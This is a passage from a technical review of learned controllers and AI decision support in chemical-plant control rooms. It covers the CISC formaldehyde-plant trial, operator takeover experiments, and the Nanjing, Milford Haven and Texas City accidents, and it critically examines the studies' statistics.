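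Engineers therefore have to add faults to the simulation themselves. They can make an analyser drift, stick a valve or weaken a catalyst, and test the controller on plants that differ from the one it trained on. Varying the simulator during training also helps, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes this technique as common in robotics. Engineers can also script an operator's interventions, such as fixing a valve in position, changing a setpoint between two decisions or switching the controller off halfway through a start-up. The nitrogen, plant-wide, cooling and HOFLON studies included none of these interventions, although each would be easy to simulate. A script can test whether the fallback takes over smoothly, but not whether a real operator would notice the problem in time.

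The next step can use the real plant without letting the controller act on it. Durkin and colleagues propose checking a controller against archived start-ups and then running it alongside the existing system to record the moves it would have made. Engineers could then see how often it disagrees with the operators and how well it predicts the results of their actions. They would not know whether its own moves would have worked better until someone carried them out.

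## Experiments with a learned assistant in a simulated control room

A European research project, Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems (CISC), tested a learned assistant in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Ninety-two participants dealt with faults in the plant, and about a quarter of them had the assistant's help. The assistant worked in advisory mode, naming the fault and recommending settings. In several published analyses of these sessions, the project's researchers consistently found that the assistant made people faster in the easier scenarios, but their findings on workload, situation awareness and overall performance conflict.

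### How the assistant finds a fault

The simulated plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Nitrogen flows into the methanol storage tank to replace the liquid that a pump draws out. If the nitrogen stops, the pressure in the tank falls and the tank can eventually implode.

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant with two levels. The upper level is an influence diagram, a network of probabilities that links measurements, possible faults, the operator's options and their consequences. The researchers built it from the plant's physical equations and their knowledge of the process, without training it on data. They divided each quantity into intervals. For tank pressure, they took 25 values from every interval of gas mass and gas volume, calculated the resulting pressures and counted how many fell into each pressure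 interval.

The diagram detects a fault when the readings do not fit together. For readings $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_n$, the conflict is

$$\text{conf}=\log\frac{P(\epsilon_1)\,P(\epsilon_2)\cdots P(\epsilon_n)}{P(\epsilon_1,\epsilon_2,\dots,\epsilon_n)}$$

A positive value means the readings occur together less often than if they were unrelated. Suppose the nitrogen controller is in automatic mode 95% of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 3% of the time, but the two coincide only 1% of the time. The conflict is then log(0.95 × 0.03 / 0.01), or about 1.0. The program next adds a possible fault to the readings. If a valve failure has a probability of 1% and all three occur together 0.9% of the time, the conflict drops to about −3.5, so the failure explains the readings.

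The diagram then compares the operator's options. If $U(a,h)$ is the value of taking action $a$ when the true situation is $h$, it recommends the action with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a)=\sum_h U(a,h)\,P(h\mid\epsilon)$$

The assistant looks ten minutes ahead in one-minute steps and gives each outcome a cost, such as about $1 million for a tank explosion. An action that cuts the chance of an explosion from 2% to 0.1% therefore lowers the expected cost by about $19,000.

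### From an interval to a valve setting

The diagram can recommend only an interval for a setting, because finer intervals soon make its tables too large. If pressure depends on two quantities, its table has 1,000 entries when all three are divided into 10 intervals and a million when they are divided into 100.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues therefore added RL agents at the lower level to choose exact values. Each agent specialises in one setting and runs only when the diagram has found a relevant fault. It receives recent measurements and expert actions, and its reward is higher the closer the measurements $y_i$ are to their setpoints:

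$$r=-\sum_i |y_i-y_{i,sp}|$$

In the first test scenario, the assistant works as follows.

1. The nitrogen controller is in automatic mode but the flow is too low. The diagram identifies a control valve failure.
2. It recommends switching to manual and setting the flow between 4 and 7 m³/h.
3. The RL agent proposes 5.6 m³/h.
4. This value is inside the interval, so the participant's screen shows it. If the agent had proposed 7.5, the screen would have shown only the interval.
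5. The participant acknowledges the suggestion and makes the changes by hand.

The interval acts like a permission, except that the assistant withholds a value outside the interval instead of clipping it to the nearest limit. This guards against a bad proposal from the RL agent, but not against the diagram identifying the wrong fault, because a value inside the wrong interval still passes. The agent's exact value may also add little to the interval. In this example, the agent proposed a valve setting of 5.6, and the midpoint of the interval was 5.5.

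### Four groups and three faults

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) describe the trial's design in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*. They divided the 92 participants into four equal groups, and each group after the first had the previous group's support plus one new feature.

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All in white | On paper | No |
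| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

The researchers call the change from group 1 to group 2 alarm rationalisation. Groups 3 and 4 differ only in the assistant's suggestion box, so comparing them isolates the assistant's effect. Comparing groups 1 and 4 would mix that effect with the effects of better alarms and on-screen procedures.

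Even so, the comparison tests only the assistant as a whole, because Group 4 received an early warning, a diagnosis, a shortened procedure and an exact value together. No group had the diagram without the RL agents, so the trial cannot show whether RL contributed anything.

Everyone faced the same three faults in the same order:

- In scenario 1, automatic control of the tank pressure fails, and the participant has to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
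- In scenario 2, the main nitrogen supply fails. The participant has to switch to a backup, which takes two minutes to start, and slow the methanol pump in the meantime.
- In scenario 3, a cooling fault threatens to overheat the reactor, and alarms flood the screen. Only a field operator can repair the fault, so the participant has to keep the reactor temperature under control until then.

Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, and the average age was 25. They watched a five-minute video, trained for 30 to 45 minutes and then spent 15 to 18 minutes on each scenario.

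### Times, ratings and questions

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) took most of their performance measures from the simulator's logs. Reaction time runs from the start of the fault until the participant switches the relevant controller from automatic to manual. In the two nitrogen scenarios, recovery time ends when the low-pressure alarm clears. A separate scale ranks the consequence from 1 (a safe plant) to 5 (an imploded tank or overheated reactor).

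In the nitrogen scenarios, "overall performance" is recovery time sorted into three classes, so it adds no information beyond recovery time itself. The researchers called the fastest quarter of recoveries "optimal", the next quarter "good" and the slower half "poor".

Participants reported their workload after each scenario using the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). They rated mental, physical and time demands, their own performance, effort and frustration from 1 to 7, and the index combines the six ratings.

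The researchers measured situation awareness in two ways. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is another questionnaire that participants fill in afterwards. Its index is

$$SART=U-(D-S)$$

where $U$ is how well they felt they understood the situation, $D$ is how demanding they found it and $S$ is how much attention they could give it. Someone who relaxes because the assistant is helping may report less concentration and get a lower score, even with the same understanding.

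The second method, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), uses questions during the scenario, without pausing the plant. The three questions covered what was happening, why, and what would happen next. Participants answered aloud, and the researchers scored each answer from 1 to 5.

### Faster on the easier faults

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 21 people from each of the last two groups. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect.

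| Scenario | Measure | Without assistant | With assistant | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switching to manual | 276 s | 107 s | Below 0.01 |
| 1 | Last valve adjustment | 339 s | 259 s | 0.07 |
| 2 | Switching to manual | 267 s | 63 s | Below 0.01 |
| 2 | Switching to the backup | 361 s | 155 s | Below 0.01 |
| 3 | Switching to manual | 190 s | 117 s | 0.14 |
| 3 | Keeping the reactor stable | 788 s | 680 s | 0.08 |

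The large gains in the first two scenarios are partly due to people learning of the fault sooner. The assistant could report it before any alarm sounded, while group 3 had to notice a falling trend or wait for the alarm. A simple early warning might have saved much of that time, but the trial did not include one.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues call the measure in the last row "response time", as they do in every scenario, and treat a lower number as better. But Amazu and colleagues define it for scenario 3 as the time the participant kept the reactor under control, up to 1,080 seconds. If both papers use the same definition, the people with the assistant lost control 108 seconds sooner. This difference could be due to chance, but it is not evidence of an improvement.

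The 2025 analysis supports the same division between easy and hard faults. Amazu and colleagues made 34 comparisons between groups 3 and 4, and 15 had p-values below 0.05, whereas chance alone would produce about two. Fourteen of those 15 were in scenarios 1 and 2. The other was in scenario 3, where people with the assistant acknowledged more alarms, but with ten comparisons in that scenario, one such result could easily be due to chance.

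Faster work did not clearly prevent failures. The failure rates of groups 3 and 4 did not differ significantly in any scenario (p = 1, 1 and 0.176). The consequences in scenario 2 were milder with the assistant (p = 0.004), which is a benefit because the scale includes air leaking into the methanol tank. In scenario 1, nearly everyone succeeded with or without the assistant, so there was little room to improve. In scenario 3, groups of 21 were too small to detect moderate effects. If 7 people had succeeded without the assistant, about 14 or 15 would have had to succeed with it for the difference to reach the usual level of statistical significance.

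### Two models of success in the hardest scenario

Amazu and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to data from all four groups. These are the estimated chances of success in scenario 3:

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The Bayesian network showed people doing best with coloured alarms and paper procedures, while the logistic regression showed them doing best with the assistant. Part of the reason may be that the regression has a single coefficient for the group number, so each step from group 1 to group 4 must change the odds of failure by the same factor, apart from the effects of the other variables. The Bayesian network can put the groups in any order. Amazu and colleagues base their conclusion on the network and suggest that simple, familiar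 procedures may work better in complex situations. The study had too few people for either ranking of groups 2, 3 and 4 to be reliable.

The direct comparisons give firmer evidence that the alarm display helped. In scenario 3, group 2 failed less often than group 1 (p = 0.034) and kept the reactor under control for longer (p = 0.002). Group 2's display differed only in using colours to show which alarms mattered. A plant can make this change without a learned controller, so a fair test of a learned controller should include it in the baseline.

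### Workload and situation awareness

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), a third analysis of the sessions, scaled every measure from 0 to 1 and averaged each person's results over the three scenarios. The group with the assistant had shorter reaction, response and recovery times and reported less workload. It recovered the plant about as often as the other group, but had lower scores for overall performance and for situation awareness on both SART and SPAM. The researchers gave no p-values for these differences and described the work as exploratory.

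Abbas and colleagues mention increased situation awareness in their abstract and again in their conclusion, where they refer to SART, but in their discussion they write that awareness was lower with the assistant. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also found lower awareness on SPAM (p below 0.01) and no significant difference on any of the ten SART items. The comparison of the two groups therefore does not support the claim of increased awareness.

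The lower overall performance of the assistant's group is probably a misunderstanding. Abbas and colleagues write in the discussion that this group performed better overall. Since the measure is based on recovery time, a group that recovers faster should not get a worse result. The data likely used higher numbers for worse classes, so a lower score was better. In the 2025 analysis, the group with the assistant performed better overall in both nitrogen scenarios (p = 0.004 and p < 0.001).

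The evidence that the assistant reduced workload is weak. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no significant difference in the NASA-TLX index (p = 0.59), although they conclude that workload fell. Of the six individual ratings, only frustration was significantly lower with the assistant (p = 0.04). The index and the six ratings make seven tests, and the probability of at least one significant result by chance is about 30% if the tests are independent.

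They also cite a lower heart rate as a sign of less stress, but that comparison covers only 31 people, and its p-value was 0.05 on one test and 0.09 on another. Abbas and colleagues also found a lower pulse, but they found higher skin conductance, which usually rises with stress. It is therefore unclear whether the assistant made the work less stressful.

### Did people understand less?

The lower SPAM scores are the most worrying result for the assistant, but the two groups answered different questions. People without the assistant had to say which alarm needed checking first and why an alarm had sounded. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* reports that people with it had to say what the assistant's advice was about and whether it was clear what to do and why.

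The groups also heard the questions at different times. Most participants heard them at about the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes, whereas those with the assistant heard them right after certain actions (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Experiment data*). The researchers who scored the answers could tell from the questions which group a participant was in.

After the participants had acted, the researchers asked all of them the same question: "what do you think will change in the system?" People with the assistant scored significantly lower here too (p below 0.01), so the different wording of the other questions cannot explain the whole gap. This question matters most in practice, because an operator who cannot predict the effect of a valve move will struggle to notice a wrong one. The difference in timing could still have affected the answers, so the result is a reasonable warning rather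 than proof.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suspect that people relied too much on the assistant and that those who worked through the full procedure learned more about the situation. They recommend using the assistant mainly when time is short and encouraging operators to follow ordinary procedures otherwise. They also suggest a "what if" display that shows the predicted effects of each option. The influence diagram already calculates these effects, so the display could prompt operators to consider them before accepting a recommendation.

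In the 2025 analysis, participants with higher SART scores failed less often, and those who reported a higher workload failed more often. This seems to support the idea that better awareness helps people avoid failures, but participants filled in both questionnaires after the scenario, when they already knew how it had gone. Someone who has just overheated a reactor is likely to report confusion and effort, whatever caused the failure. The SPAM scores, which the researchers collected during the scenario, were not retained as predictors in the model.

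### People used the assistant differently

Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the participants looked. According to Abbas and colleagues, some people with the assistant read only its list of steps, while others also watched the exact RL value. They also describe one participant who mainly used the ordinary procedures and another who checked the assistant's advice against them. These differences can't be seen in a trial that reports only one average for the group.

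The researchers compared six of these participants in pairs. In one pair, the participant who relied on the ordinary procedures took longer, set off more alarms and opened more displays than the one who followed the assistant and its exact values. In another, the participant who followed only the steps recovered faster than the one who also tracked the exact value, but had worse situation awareness. These comparisons can suggest what to study next, but personal skill could explain any of the differences.

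Within the group that had the assistant, people who stayed closer to the RL values recovered faster and had higher SPAM scores. This seems to contradict the comparison between groups, in which the assistant was associated with lower awareness. Their scores may have been higher because two of the three questions for this group were about the assistant's advice, so people who had read it carefully could answer them better. More capable participants may also have been better at both following advice and answering questions.

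Abbas and colleagues highlighted correlations above 0.4. In a group of about 25 people, two unrelated measures will correlate that strongly about one time in 20, and the study examined dozens of measures, so some of these correlations may be due to chance. Puzzlingly, people who saw the assistant as extra work tended to react faster and have fewer alarms. They may have given it the most attention.

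### An assistant that was nearly always right

The participants had good reason to trust the assistant because its developers had built it for the faults in the test. Modelling the whole plant was too much work, so Mietkiewicz and colleagues made a model of the tank and a smaller one for scenario 3. Abbas and colleagues measure how far people strayed from the RL values, which they treat as ideal.

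The assistant's advice could change during a scenario. In scenario 2, it first diagnoses a control valve fault, then correctly identifies the supply failure when the flow is still low after ten seconds. In scenario 3, its first recommendation does not solve the problem, and it then tells the participant to call the supervisor. The researchers describe no scenario in which it stayed wrong. The trial therefore shows how people perform with good advice, but not how many would follow a wrong recommendation for a valve setting. The researchers could easily test this by making the diagram report the wrong fault in one session and recording who notices, how quickly and after which actions.

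The setting also favoured alertness, because each fault began one minute after the start and participants knew that something would go wrong within the session. Professional operators might handle the faults better because of their experience, or notice them later because they have other units to watch. The scenarios ran in a fixed order with the hardest, Scenario 3, last, so the effect of its difficulty cannot be separated from the effects of practice or tiredness.

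The participant counts also differ between the papers. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report 48 people, 23 without the assistant and 25 with it. Abbas and colleagues give the same group sizes but a total of 47. In the 2025 analysis, each group has 23 members, but the results include only 21 in each of the last two groups, with no explanation for the missing ones. These differences are too small to remove the large gains in speed, but they could move a p-value of 0.05 or 0.08 across the usual threshold.

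One measure, "accuracy", is too unclear to use. It is the squared difference between a participant's setting and the middle of the range in the written procedure, so a higher number should mean a worse result. Yet both Abbas and colleagues and the 2025 analysis treat higher accuracy as better, without stating whether they reversed the scale. The 2025 analysis also replaced six missing values with zeros, which are perfect scores on the original scale. The target stays fixed while the assistant's advice changes, so a participant who correctly followed the advice could get a worse score.

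### Predicting whether the operator will cope

Abbas and colleagues propose a further layer that would monitor the operator as well as the plant. It uses a hidden Markov model, which infers a state that cannot be observed directly by using a series of recorded observations. These include plant measurements, alarms and the participant's actions on the screen, such as opening a procedure or switching a controller to manual. The model has three hidden states, one of which the researchers link to failure.

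If $q_t$ is the hidden state at time $t$ and $x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}$ are the records so far, the model predicts the next state by

$$P(q_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})=\sum_{q_{t-1}}P(q_t\mid q_{t-1})\,P(q_{t-1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

In a simplified example, the operator is either coping or struggling. Each minute, a coping operator has a 5% chance of starting to struggle, and a struggling one has a 90% chance of continuing. If the model's current estimate is a 20% chance that the operator is struggling, the predicted chance for the next minute is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 22%. If the operator then opens several irrelevant displays, which a struggling operator is four times as likely to do as a coping one, the estimate rises to 53%.

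The assistant would use this estimate to suggest that the operator either recover the plant manually or let the RL agent do it. It could also check the operator's actions and warn about their consequences, or alert a supervisor. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that reporting an operator's state to a supervisor raises ethical questions.

Abbas and colleagues tested only the prediction, on recordings from the trial. In scenario 3, the model identified failures with 95.8% accuracy, often well before they happened. They do not describe a test on operators whose recordings were not used to build the model, so accuracy with new operators could be much lower. The inputs also include plant measurements, so the model could predict an overheated reactor from its rising temperature without learning much about the operator. They had not yet checked whether the hidden states correspond to workload or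 awareness.

The 2025 analysis gives a more careful estimate because the researchers repeatedly tested their Bayesian network on data left out of the fitting. They wanted to predict failure from ordinary control-system logs, since operators are unlikely to wear eye trackers or electrodes every day. The network was right 89.5% of the time, compared with 72% for always predicting success. It missed 22% of the failures and gave false warnings in 6% of the successful cases. The number of alarms and the choice of scenario were the best predictors. Reaction time, which the assistant had improved most, had no predictive value.

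These error rates would cause more trouble in a real control room, where failures are rarer. If operators failed in 1 of every 100 upsets, only about one warning in eight would be correct. The network also uses totals from the whole scenario, such as the final number of alarms, which nobody knows while there is still time to act. Amazu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and plan to use models that update as events unfold.

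Abbas and colleagues would let the RL agent act only after the operator confirms, but the request would arrive just when the model predicts that the operator is failing, so it might go unanswered. If the agent acted without an answer, a false warning could take control of the valve from an operator who was coping well, and who may have to take it back minutes later. The researchers have not tested either version with people.

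## Taking control back: experiments and accident reports

Eventually an operator has to take a valve back from a controller that has run well for months. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants with conventional automation, Bainbridge (1983) explained why this is hard. She argued that engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators the rest, such as unfamiliar faults and failures of the automation itself. Meanwhile, the automation does the everyday work in which operators used to learn their skills.

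### What operators lose

An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice makes it swing around the target. Because this skill fades without use, someone who has watched an automatic plant for a year may control it like a novice. Operators also tend to take over when something is wrong with the plant, which demands more skill than usual. Those who are out of practice may be unable to tell whether a strange response comes from a fault or from their own misjudged adjustment.

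Operators also lose track of the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over quickly from a controller doesn't have that time.

Close monitoring would help, but people are bad at it. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installs a controller because it makes better decisions than people, even an attentive operator cannot check each decision and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. That judgment is harder still when the controller is a neural network.

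Her main remedy is practice, which operators could get by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is impossible, by training on a simulator. A crude simulator is enough to teach them how the process behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should also cover general strategies. She expected operators of the most reliable plants to need the most training, since they get the least practice at work.

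Bainbridge suggested the manual period but cited no trial of it. She did know of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

### Twelve seconds in air traffic control

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested how quickly people step in when automation misses something. In the experiment, 204 students at the University of Western Australia directed simulated air traffic, with about eight aircraft on the screen at a time. The students had to spot pairs that would pass too close to each other and send one aircraft 1,000 feet higher.

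After half an hour of manual practice, each student worked with one of two kinds of automation. For 102 students, the automation highlighted all pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, including some that would narrowly miss each other, and the student decided what to do. For the other 102, it resolved the conflicts itself. Thirty conflicts occurred over three half-hour sessions. The first kind of automation highlighted 24 of them, the second resolved the same 24, and both missed the other six.

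Students whose automation resolved conflicts by itself took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the conflicts it missed than students who only had highlighting (p < 0.01). Both groups caught about the same number of these conflicts (p = 0.14). The highlighting group responded faster but made more unnecessary interventions. The times cover only conflicts that a student resolved, which leaves out the worst cases. Everyone had some automation in these sessions, so the results do not show whether highlighting also slowed people down.

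The direction of this result probably carries over to plants, but its size does not. A student could fix a missed conflict with a few clicks, whereas a column operator may have to find the cause among dozens of measurements and then steer the column for an hour. The experiment therefore tested whether students noticed a conflict much more than it tested their manual skill, which they had practised the same day. The automation also failed about every 15 minutes, while a plant's controller may fail once a year, so operators would presumably be slower to suspect it.

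Griffiths and colleagues also asked the students every three minutes about their workload, fatigue and trust. For each point that workload rose above a student's own average on a ten-point scale, the student was 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict. For fatigue the figure was 1.40. Rising trust was associated with better results, although an earlier experiment by the same group had linked it to slower responses. The earlier experiment would therefore support a system that reduced automation whenever trust rose, but this one would not.

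### Automating information but not decisions

According to Griffiths and colleagues, a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which pooled the results of many experiments, found that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but worsens situation awareness and performance after a failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. They expect it mainly when designers move from automation that supplies information to automation that chooses or carries out actions. The air traffic experiment compared one system of each kind. Takeover was slower with the more automated system, as expected, but the reduction in workload could have been due to chance (p = 0.08).

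A plant could therefore automate the collection and analysis of measurements as far as possible, and leave operators some of the decisions they would have to make in a takeover. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier drone research consistent with this, in which people gained more from automation that asked for consent before acting than from manual work or full automation.

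This remedy gives operators more to do, and asking for their consent does not guarantee that they understand the plant. In the formaldehyde trial, the assistant only gave advice, but its users still scored lower on questions about what would happen next.

### Steering several variables by hand

When a controller fails, someone has to do its work until it runs again. Zhang, Yin and Wang studied this in *Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System Based on Dynamical Pattern Recognition* (2017), using AutoCAMS, a simulation of the air supply in a spacecraft cabin. Four automatic controllers keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and temperature within narrow ranges. When one fails, the participant operates the valves, cooler or heater with a mouse. The four variables affect each other, much as steam and reflux do in a distillation column, so manual control gets difficult when several controllers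 fail together.

Seven graduate students took part, each with more than ten hours of training. Each of their two sessions had six 15-minute stages, with one, three, four, four, three and then one controller out of action. Their ratings of effort, fatigue and anxiety varied significantly between the stages. The failures followed a set programme, so the experiment measured how hard manual control is but did not test how quickly people notice a fault.

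Zhang and colleagues also recorded brain and heart signals and trained a program to sort each ten-second period into one of five levels of mental load. It was correct about 80% of the time. They then simulated a system that used this estimate to move control tasks between the person and the computer, and overall performance improved. However, they did not test the system with people, and they cite a flight experiment in which frequent reallocation of tasks could itself increase the load.

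When a plant operator takes over because a controller has failed, the system cannot relieve the operator by handing work back to the same controller. It needs a working substitute for each variable. A learned controller that moves four valves should therefore have four PID loops behind it that operators can switch on one at a time. An operator could then take the valve that needs attention and leave the other three to the loops.

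### Two trainees and an instructor that makes mistakes

The experiment closest to a real plant takeover comes from an air separation plant at a steelworks in Nanjing. When the steelworks needs 5% more oxygen, an operator working by hand typically makes 80 to 100 moves in 20 minutes. An MPC normally does this work under the operator's supervision.

*Shadow operator* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual instructor built around a similar MPC. On the plant's training simulator, it can demonstrate a load change, share control of the valves with a trainee, give advice or take over on request. It can also make deliberate mistakes by aiming for wrong targets, moving valves at mismatched speeds or using false measurements. The trainee watches and must decide whether to leave it in control.

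Yang and colleagues compared only two trainees, both novices with similar test results, chosen from a group of five. They randomly assigned one to train with the virtual instructor and the other with the plant's chief operator. The virtual instructor's trainee did worse in the first eight of 27 examinations and better from the ninth. In the last six, this trainee averaged 91.7 points out of 100, compared with 85.3 for the other.

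Both trainees then supervised three load changes in which the instructor made mistakes. The shortest delay between a wrong decision and a takeover was 114 seconds. The trainee who had worked with the virtual instructor took over earlier and scored higher.

Each method had only one trainee, so the difference could come from the people as easily as from the training. Yang and colleagues plan to recruit more. By their description, practice with the controller's wrong moves is also unlikely to explain the difference, because they switched off the mistakes during training and used them only in the final test. If the training helped, it was probably because the trainee had learned how the controller normally behaves and could see when it behaved strangely.

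Yang and colleagues attribute the delay of nearly two minutes to the plant, which takes time to show the effect of a wrong move. Watching the measurements more closely cannot remove this part of the delay, but a screen that also showed the controller's targets and next moves might, because operators could see a wrong target before the plant responded to it. Bainbridge similarly proposed that when people must monitor a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods and work at a pace that they can follow.

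### A false reading in Nanjing

The idea for the virtual instructor came from an accident at the same plant. While the MPC was changing the load, nitrogen got into the argon purification section and disrupted it, an event operators call a nitrogen blockage. The MPC, a conventional controller, gave a high weight to an analyser that read about 2.6% below the true value. Yang and colleagues attribute the accident to a machine algorithm, but any controller that relied on the same reading, learned or not, could have made the same mistake.

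The operators could see the MPC's moves but did not recognise them as abnormal. They switched it off only when the argon content at the top of a column dropped below 97% and set off an alarm. Their manual control was slow and inefficient, and the argon content fell below 92%, the point at which the plant must stop production. The accident lasted six hours, wasted a large amount of argon and disrupted steelmaking.

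This fits Bainbridge's argument well, since the operators noticed the problem late and then controlled the plant badly. But it does not show that lack of practice was the reason. Yang and colleagues do not report how often these operators had controlled the plant by hand, and they developed the training they present as the remedy. A blockage may also be hard to reverse even for an expert. Nobody can rerun the six hours with a better-trained crew, or with the same crew and a correct analyser, to compare the results.

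### Milford Haven, 1994

According to the Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the control system at the Welsh refinery showed operators that a valve was open when it was shut. The screens gave no adequate overview of the process, and the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

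An operator who wrongly believes a valve is open will look for the problem somewhere else, and a learned controller that receives the same signal would have no better information. The remedy is to compare the valve's reported position with an independent measurement, such as the flow through it. If the system shows an open valve but the flow meter reads zero, one of them is wrong, and a simple rule can raise a warning long before a tank or column fills up.

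HSE also lists poor maintenance and a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed. It found that all these weaknesses were present on the day, but its findings cannot establish how much each contributed, or whether operators with better screens would have shut the unit down in time.

### Texas City, 2005

The explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reconstructs it almost minute by minute. Operators were restarting a 52-metre distillation tower after a month of maintenance. Liquid should have collected in the bottom few metres and flowed out to storage through a valve. The operator at the control board closed that valve after a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full, and let feed keep flowing in.

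The level transmitter covered only a short span near the bottom of the tower. Once the liquid had risen past it, the reading began to fall:

| Time | Reading | Level implied by the reading | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of night filling | 99% | 2.7 m | 4 m |
| 11:16 | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The board operator believed the falling level reading because he expected the level to drop as the tower heated up. A separate high-level alarm should have sounded at 2.4 metres but did not. A flow meter showed liquid leaving the tower when little or none was. The ordinary high-level alarm had been on since 3:09 in the morning, but this was not unusual. Over 19 start-ups in five years, it had been on for more than 50 hours.

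At 13:14 liquid spilled over the top of the tower and the relief valves opened. Six minutes later the escaping vapour exploded.

The operators could have found the problem by comparing how much liquid had entered the tower with how much had left. The start-up procedure neither required nor explained this calculation. The board operator was also responsible for two other units, and the supervisor who knew this unit had left at 10:47 because of a family emergency. Operators had worked 12-hour shifts since the shutdown began a month earlier. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board counted fatigue among the causes, which fits the effect of fatigue in the air traffic experiment.

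Automation played a different part here than in Nanjing. The procedure called for automatic level control with a setpoint of 50%, but the operator had the valve in manual, which removed a protection. Even with the faulty transmitter, an automatic controller would probably have kept opening the valve and drained the tower, because all the false readings in the table are above 50%.

Operators kept the level high and often controlled it by hand as a precaution, because it had swung sharply in 14 of the 19 start-ups and a tower that ran empty could damage the furnace. From all this practice they had learned to avoid a low level, but not how dangerous a high one was. Bainbridge's remedy of regular manual control would not have corrected this, because practice has to include the dangerous cases. Investigators criticised BP for not using simulators to train for them.

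BP and the investigators drew different conclusions. BP's final report named staff's failure to follow procedures as a critical factor, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) blamed organisational and safety deficiencies at every level of the company. Its earlier *CSB Issues Preliminary Findings in BP Texas City Refinery Accident* held that the tower should not have been started with a faulty level indicator, alarm and control valve. Operators had reported the faulty transmitter before the start-up, but supervisors had put off the repair.

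The record of earlier start-ups helps in judging this dispute. Only one of the 19 start-ups kept both level and pressure within their limits, yet the 18 before the accident ended without an explosion. Breaking the procedure was therefore normal at the unit and did not by itself lead to disaster. An investigation can establish this, but it cannot rerun the day without one cause, such as the broken alarm, to see whether the tower still overflows.

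### Ten minutes from alarm to trip

Engineers can work out in advance how long an operator would have to take over. If a level $L$ is rising at a steady rate $r$, the time until a protective trip stops the equipment is

$$T=\frac{L_{trip}-L}{r}$$

A level that starts at 80% and rises by 0.5 percentage points a minute reaches a trip at 95% after 30 minutes. If the alarm sounds at 90%, the operator has 10 minutes left. In that time the operator has to notice the alarm, find the cause and act, and the plant has to respond.

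| Measured interval | Time | Left of 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest takeover after a wrong decision (Yang and colleagues) | 1.9 min | 8.1 min |
| Average switch to manual in the formaldehyde trial, scenario 1, no assistant | 4.6 min | 5.4 min |
| Average switch to the backup supply, scenario 2, no assistant | 6.0 min | 4.0 min |
| From opening the valve to the first outflow at Texas City | 17 min | None |

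The first three times were measured from the fault or wrong decision, not from an alarm, so an operator responding to an alarm might be faster. But the participants were alert and had a single task, and two of the figures are averages, which many participants exceeded. A plant should plan for its slower operators on a difficult night shift. It should also expect some of them to respond wrongly; HSE's planning figure is one failure in ten.

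The plant's own response can use up the rest of the time. If the level keeps rising for 5 minutes after the operator acts, an operator who needs 4.6 minutes to act stops the rise 24 seconds before the trip, and one who needs 6 minutes is too late. A 12-second delay, which seemed trivial for a column, would halve the first operator's margin.

The margin also shrinks if a faulty controller makes matters worse. At 1.5 points a minute, the time from alarm to trip is 3 minutes 20 seconds. Even the fastest takeover in Nanjing would leave the plant less than a minute and a half to respond.

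### Warning earlier

An earlier warning is the obvious way to gain time, and it probably accounts for part of the time the assistant saved in the formaldehyde trial.

Lowering the alarm from 90% to 86% would give the operator 18 minutes instead of 10. It would also sound more often in harmless situations, and the crew at Texas City had learned to work with an alarm that was nearly always on. A better rule might give a warning when the predicted time to the trip falls below 20 minutes:

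$$\frac{95-L}{r}<20$$

If the level is rising at 0.5 points a minute, this warning comes on when it passes 85%. If the level is steady at 88%, the warning does not come on. The rate needs to be averaged over a few minutes, or measurement noise will cause false warnings.

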